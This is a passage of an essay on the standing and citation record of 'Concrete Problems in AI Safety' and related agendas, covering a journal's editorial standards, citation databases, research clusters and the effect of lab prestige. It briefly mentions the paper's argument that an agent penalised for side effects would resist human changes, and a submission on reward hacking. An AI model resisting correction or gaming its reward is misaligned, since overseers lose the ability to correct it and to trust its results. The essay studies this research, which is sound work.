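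The third is much stricter than TMLR's test of whether some readers would be interested. The editors say that a paper that might be useful to someone at some time belongs on arXiv or at a venue that judges only correctness. arXiv may no longer accept it, however, if it is a survey or position paper.

They also want every paper to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They welcome experiments that test such a claim.

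*Concrete Problems* contains arguments of this kind. Amodei and colleagues argued that an agent penalised for any difference between the present state and the initial one would have a reason to resist changes made by people. That claim is specific enough for someone to refute with a counterexample or a simulation, unlike "side effects are an important problem". Krakovna and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they used a simulated conveyor belt to expose a flaw in the next version of the penalty.

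The editors reject some kinds of paper without review, including "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution" and surveys "without deep synthesis". An agenda can therefore get in only if it offers more than a list of problems. *Concrete Problems* would have a fair chance because it raises objections to simple remedies and sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. *Unsolved Problems* would have a weaker chance, since it covers more topics in less depth and some of them, such as forecasting tools for political leaders, are far from the journal's subject. The RLHF survey would be helped by its division of problems into tractable and fundamental, a claim that could turn out to be false. Its proposal for disclosure by companies would fit poorly, because the journal is unlikely to review work on governance for now.

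Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda suits the journal better than any of these. The editors especially welcome work on decision theory and agent foundations, and they prefer ideas that might apply to future superintelligent systems over ideas tied to present designs. Amodei and colleagues had distinguished their own work from this kind when they wrote for machine learning researchers.

The same editors would also reject much of what machine learning conferences publish. Their list of common desk rejections includes benchmark and dataset papers, and "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance". The invented submission on reward hacking proposes such a technique, with five reward models and a penalty for length. More baselines and an ablation might have got it into ICML, but they wouldn't help with these editors. The paper would need something like a proof of when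 it is safe to maximise the lowest of several learned rewards, and the experiment on 500 questions could then serve as a check on the proof.

The journal asks for a public preprint of every submission, on arXiv or one of four other servers. arXiv posts computer science surveys only after a journal has accepted them, so for surveys this request would be circular. The editors exempt types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't permit, and ask authors to explain the problem in a note when they submit.

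## How often these papers are cited, and why

arXiv's moderators might refuse *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* today, but few papers on the subject have as many citations. By 2025 Google Scholar had found 3,661 works that cite it, or about 400 for each year since its release. The average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 has 28 citations and the average AI article 16, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, is a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

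### Why the counts disagree

One citation aggregator listed 2,149 citations for *Concrete Problems*, 41% fewer than Google Scholar. Both counts can be accurate for the sources they cover. Google Scholar searches the web and counts references in preprints, student theses and reports as well as in journals. Many other databases depend on reference lists supplied by publishers, so they miss theses and preprints that never reached a journal. AI safety researchers leave much of their work in those forms. Google Scholar also overcounts, for example by treating a preprint and its conference version as two citing works.

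Some of the gap may come from when the citations were counted. But at 400 citations a year, the aggregator's count would have to be almost four years out of date to explain the whole gap.

A citation count can also be too low if a database lists a paper's preprint and published version separately. Ngo and colleagues' paper and the RLHF survey each have both versions.

Averages for the whole field depend on what counts as AI safety, and ETO says that no authoritative definition exists. It trained a model to identify safety research, very broadly defined, and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. These averaged 28 citations each, compared with 33 in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022. The later edition dropped a year of older articles and added a year of new ones, which probably explains most of the fall.

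### Old papers, new papers and a growing field

Total citation counts favour older papers, which have had more time to be cited. Several studies note this, including *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which suggests that citations may appear to decline because researchers have not had time to cite papers published after 2020. The RLHF survey came out seven years after *Concrete Problems* and would need about 1,350 citations by December 2026 to average 400 a year.

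Dividing a paper's citations by its age doesn't make the comparison fair, because the number of people who might cite a safety paper has grown. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5% of the papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 to 1,290.

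An agenda released in 2023 therefore had far more potential readers in its first two years than *Concrete Problems* did. *Concrete Problems* has averaged 400 citations a year, but it was probably cited less than that at first and much more in recent years.

### Experimental papers and agendas on other subjects

Experimental papers can be cited even more often. Toner and Acharya (2022) reported in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers, had more than 6,000 citations. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with tiny changes that lead an image classifier to mistake a school bus for an ostrich.

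A fairer comparison would use experimental papers that share an author with *Concrete Problems*, such as Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. That paper was not among the three most cited works, all from 2009 or earlier, in the reward-learning research that Toner and Acharya examined. They warned, however, that their method could have put papers using deep reinforcement learning in a different group. They also collected their data before ChatGPT made RLHF famous.

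Research agendas are also well cited in other parts of machine learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Peter Kairouz and a large team, reviews ways to train a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices, and lists the problems that remain unsolved. It has 1,156 citations in Exaly's *Top Articles*, a ranking from a citation database. It is the fourth most cited of 67 papers in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning*, a journal of long surveys. The top two papers account for well over half of the journal's citations, and the other 65 average about 185 each, about a sixth of the federated learning paper's total.

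| Paper | Citations | Source and date of count | Rough yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 3,661 | Google Scholar, 2025 | 400 |
| *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) | More than 6,000 | Toner and Acharya, 2022 | 850 |
| *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (preprint 2019) | 1,156 | Exaly, by May 2024 | 260 |

The three counts come from different databases, so only large differences between them mean much. The paper on federated learning would probably have a considerably higher count on Google Scholar.

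In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), another well-known agenda, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim asked researchers to define interpretability and agree on how to test it. The most cited paper in the interpretability research that Toner and Acharya studied presented a technique for seeing what happens inside image-recognition networks. It had more than twice as many citations as any other paper in that group, which may have included Doshi-Velez and Kim's agenda.

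### Agendas that few people cite

All these agendas are famous, and a study of famous papers can easily mistake a common feature for a cause of success. Suppose that researchers publish 60 agendas, of which 40 propose experiments and 20 don't. Four of the 40 become famous, as do two of the 20, so the success rate is 10% in both groups. Someone who reads only the six famous agendas will find that two thirds of them propose experiments, and may wrongly conclude that this helped them become famous.

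Less successful agendas are harder to find because fewer people mention them. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Jacob Steinhardt listed three of his "position papers on research agendas for AI safety": *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems* and *AI Alignment Research Overview*. The third is much less known than the other two, so Steinhardt's reputation evidently wasn't enough to make it a standard reference.

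Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and *Research Priorities* both appeared before *Concrete Problems*, but neither became the usual citation for technical safety research. Any explanation for the success of *Concrete Problems* should also account for these two cases.

### Where Concrete Problems sits on CSET's map

Toner and Acharya worked with CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters according to their citations of one another. They looked for clusters about robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in four steps:

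1. They took search terms from three overviews of AI safety.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
4. They checked a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13, and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant.

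The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers. Clusters made up mostly of AI research held over 1.9 million, so safety accounted for less than 1% of them. Under ETO's broader definition, the share is about 2%.

Toner and Acharya found *Concrete Problems* outside the eight clusters, in a ninth that they described as a "grab bag" of work on the future of AI. They judged only 41% of the 1,268 papers in that cluster relevant to AI safety. *Concrete Problems* was the second most cited work there, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

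This grouping is strange for a paper that, in Toner and Acharya's words, "was written by AI researchers for AI researchers". People may cite it mainly when they discuss the risks of AI in general, or the clustering may hide its technical readers. Suppose a paper has 100 citations from research on robustness, 100 from reward learning, 100 from robotics and 200 from general writing about AI risk. A method that assigns each paper to the cluster it has the most links with would put it with the general writing, even though 60% of its citations are technical. A paper about five different problems is particularly likely to be misplaced in this way.

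The placement is still moderate evidence that *Concrete Problems* is used as a general reference. If one technical field had treated it as a founding paper, it would probably have been placed in that field, as the early papers on adversarial examples were.

In the same data, the most cited work on reward learning was a survey, Brenna Argall and colleagues' 2009 review of robots that learn from demonstrations. The most cited works on robustness and interpretability were papers with new results. Three subjects are too few to show whether surveys generally attract more citations than other papers.

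Experimental papers can also serve as convenient references. Toner and Acharya thought that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had become the "go-to summary" of early work on its subject, so some of its 6,000 citations probably have little to do with its experiments.

### What a citation can mean

Researchers may cite a paper as the source of a problem, method or term that their new work uses. They may also cite it to support a claim, such as that badly chosen objectives are dangerous, or mention it in passing, often in a string of references in the introduction. The invented submission on reward hacking would have cited *Concrete Problems* in passing, and another reference could have replaced it without any other change to the submission.

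*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) similarly distinguishes foundational citations from "throwaway" ones. AI-related papers still received almost twice as many foundational citations as other papers. Throwaway citations therefore don't fully explain the high citation counts of AI research, though agenda papers may differ from AI research as a whole.

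Eight papers show how researchers have used *Concrete Problems*:

| Citing paper | Use of *Concrete Problems* | Type of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Credited for the problem of side effects | Source |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Cited for a general worry about objectives and for odd behaviour in Pong | Supporting claim |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | Source of the vase problem and of a penalty that they tested and improved | Source |
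| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Quoted as motivation; they rejected one of its suggested measures | Source |
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | Last of five references on safe exploration | Passing mention |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Original list, which they revised and expanded | Source |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Source of the term "scalable oversight" | Source |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | Part of a short history of the field | Supporting claim |

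Five of the eight citing works examined used the paper as a source. The eight were hand-picked from follow-up experiments, later agendas and one study of the field, so they greatly overstate how often people engage with the paper. Passing mentions would almost certainly be more common in a random sample of the 3,661 citing works.

The sample shows that the type of citation can be a poor guide to influence. Christiano et al. and Ray et al. cite *Concrete Problems* only in passing, even though Amodei co-wrote all three papers.

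A citation can also give a paper too much credit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes *Concrete Problems* as the paper that defined a technical agenda from which AI alignment, control and interpretability emerged. But Soares and Fallenstein were already writing about aligned systems in 2014, and the leading paper on interpretability in CSET's data came out that year too. Histories like this one give later authors a reason to cite *Concrete Problems* as the origin of the field, whether or not their own subject began there.

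To measure the separation between research on AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. They chose this over citations because citations are noisy and an imperfect measure of how readers received a work. In their sample of 6,442 papers, 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same community.

### Famous authors and laboratories

Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI. Their present fame can't explain the early success of *Concrete Problems*, though it may attract some readers now. In June 2018, before Anthropic existed, *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) called the paper "one of the most important pieces on AI safety". That praise was not entirely independent, because the Future of Life Institute, which published the summary, had helped pay for Christiano's work on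 the paper.

The authors' employers mattered from the beginning. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 include three of the institutions behind *Concrete Problems*. ETO also gives separate figures for the most cited tenth of safety articles, which make it possible to work out an average for the rest:

| Affiliation | Safety articles | Citations per article | Share in the most cited tenth | Citations per article outside that tenth |
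|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 33% | 33 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 21% | 28 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 21% | 25 |
| All US organisations | 11,829 | 48.1 | 14% | 18 |

Safety articles with a Google author have about four times as many citations as the American average. Most of the difference comes from a few very successful articles, but Google's average is still nearly twice as high without the top tenth. Google may do better research or choose more popular subjects, so these figures are roughly an upper limit on the effect of its name. IBM is also famous, but its safety articles average only 45 citations.

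Google's articles in the most cited tenth average 540 citations. *Concrete Problems* has nearly seven times that many on Google Scholar, although it has had more time to accumulate them. Coming from a famous laboratory probably helped it considerably, but most papers from such laboratories are cited far less.

*Concrete Problems* also had well-connected authors. In the week of its release, Open Philanthropy highly recommended the paper, described four of its authors as "friends and technical advisors", and told readers that the paper showed the sort of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. A researcher who wanted a grant had a practical reason to read the paper and to present a project as work on one of its five problems.

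### Timing and wording

Amodei and colleagues released their list just as the field began to grow. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports increasing growth in publications since 2016. Researchers who entered the field in those years needed something to cite, and later researchers could copy the reference from their papers. An early paper can therefore stay more cited than better introductions that appear later.

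*Unsolved Problems* shared two authors with the 2016 agenda and came from researchers at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, which gave it much the same prestige. Yet Roytburg and Miller name only the 2016 agenda in their account of how philosophical worries became technical research. Being published five years earlier seems to matter a good deal when authors choose an origin for the field.

Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda became the usual reference even though Soares and Fallenstein's appeared in 2014, so being early was not enough by itself. Machine learning researchers could cite the 2016 agenda without taking a position on superintelligence, which probably helped. But the two agendas also differed in their subjects and in the fame of the laboratories behind them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

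*Research Priorities* fits this explanation less well, because it was early and used familiar language. But it covered so many topics that a researcher working on reward hacking would have found little in it to cite. *Concrete Problems* gave each problem a name, a definition and its own section, so researchers in five different areas could cite the same paper.

### How much research it guided

A paper can receive thousands of passing citations without changing what anyone works on. The best evidence that *Concrete Problems* changed research directions is the later work on side effects, but that literature is small and could account for only a modest part of the paper's 3,661 citations.

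For the other problems, the paper's influence is difficult to separate from the growth of research that was already under way. Toner and Acharya used "safe exploration" as a search term but left out "distributional shift" because people across machine learning used that term. A study of new robustness methods might cite *Concrete Problems* for the term without being otherwise influenced by it. Safe reinforcement learning is one of the main themes in the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews, but research on it also began before 2016.

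Guidance to researchers is therefore a weak explanation for the number of citations. Timing, prestige and convenience explain it better, because they apply to every author who needs a reference for AI safety, including those who never read past the abstract. The few papers on side effects are better evidence of influence than the thousands of other citations, because they would have needed different experiments if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had listed different problems.
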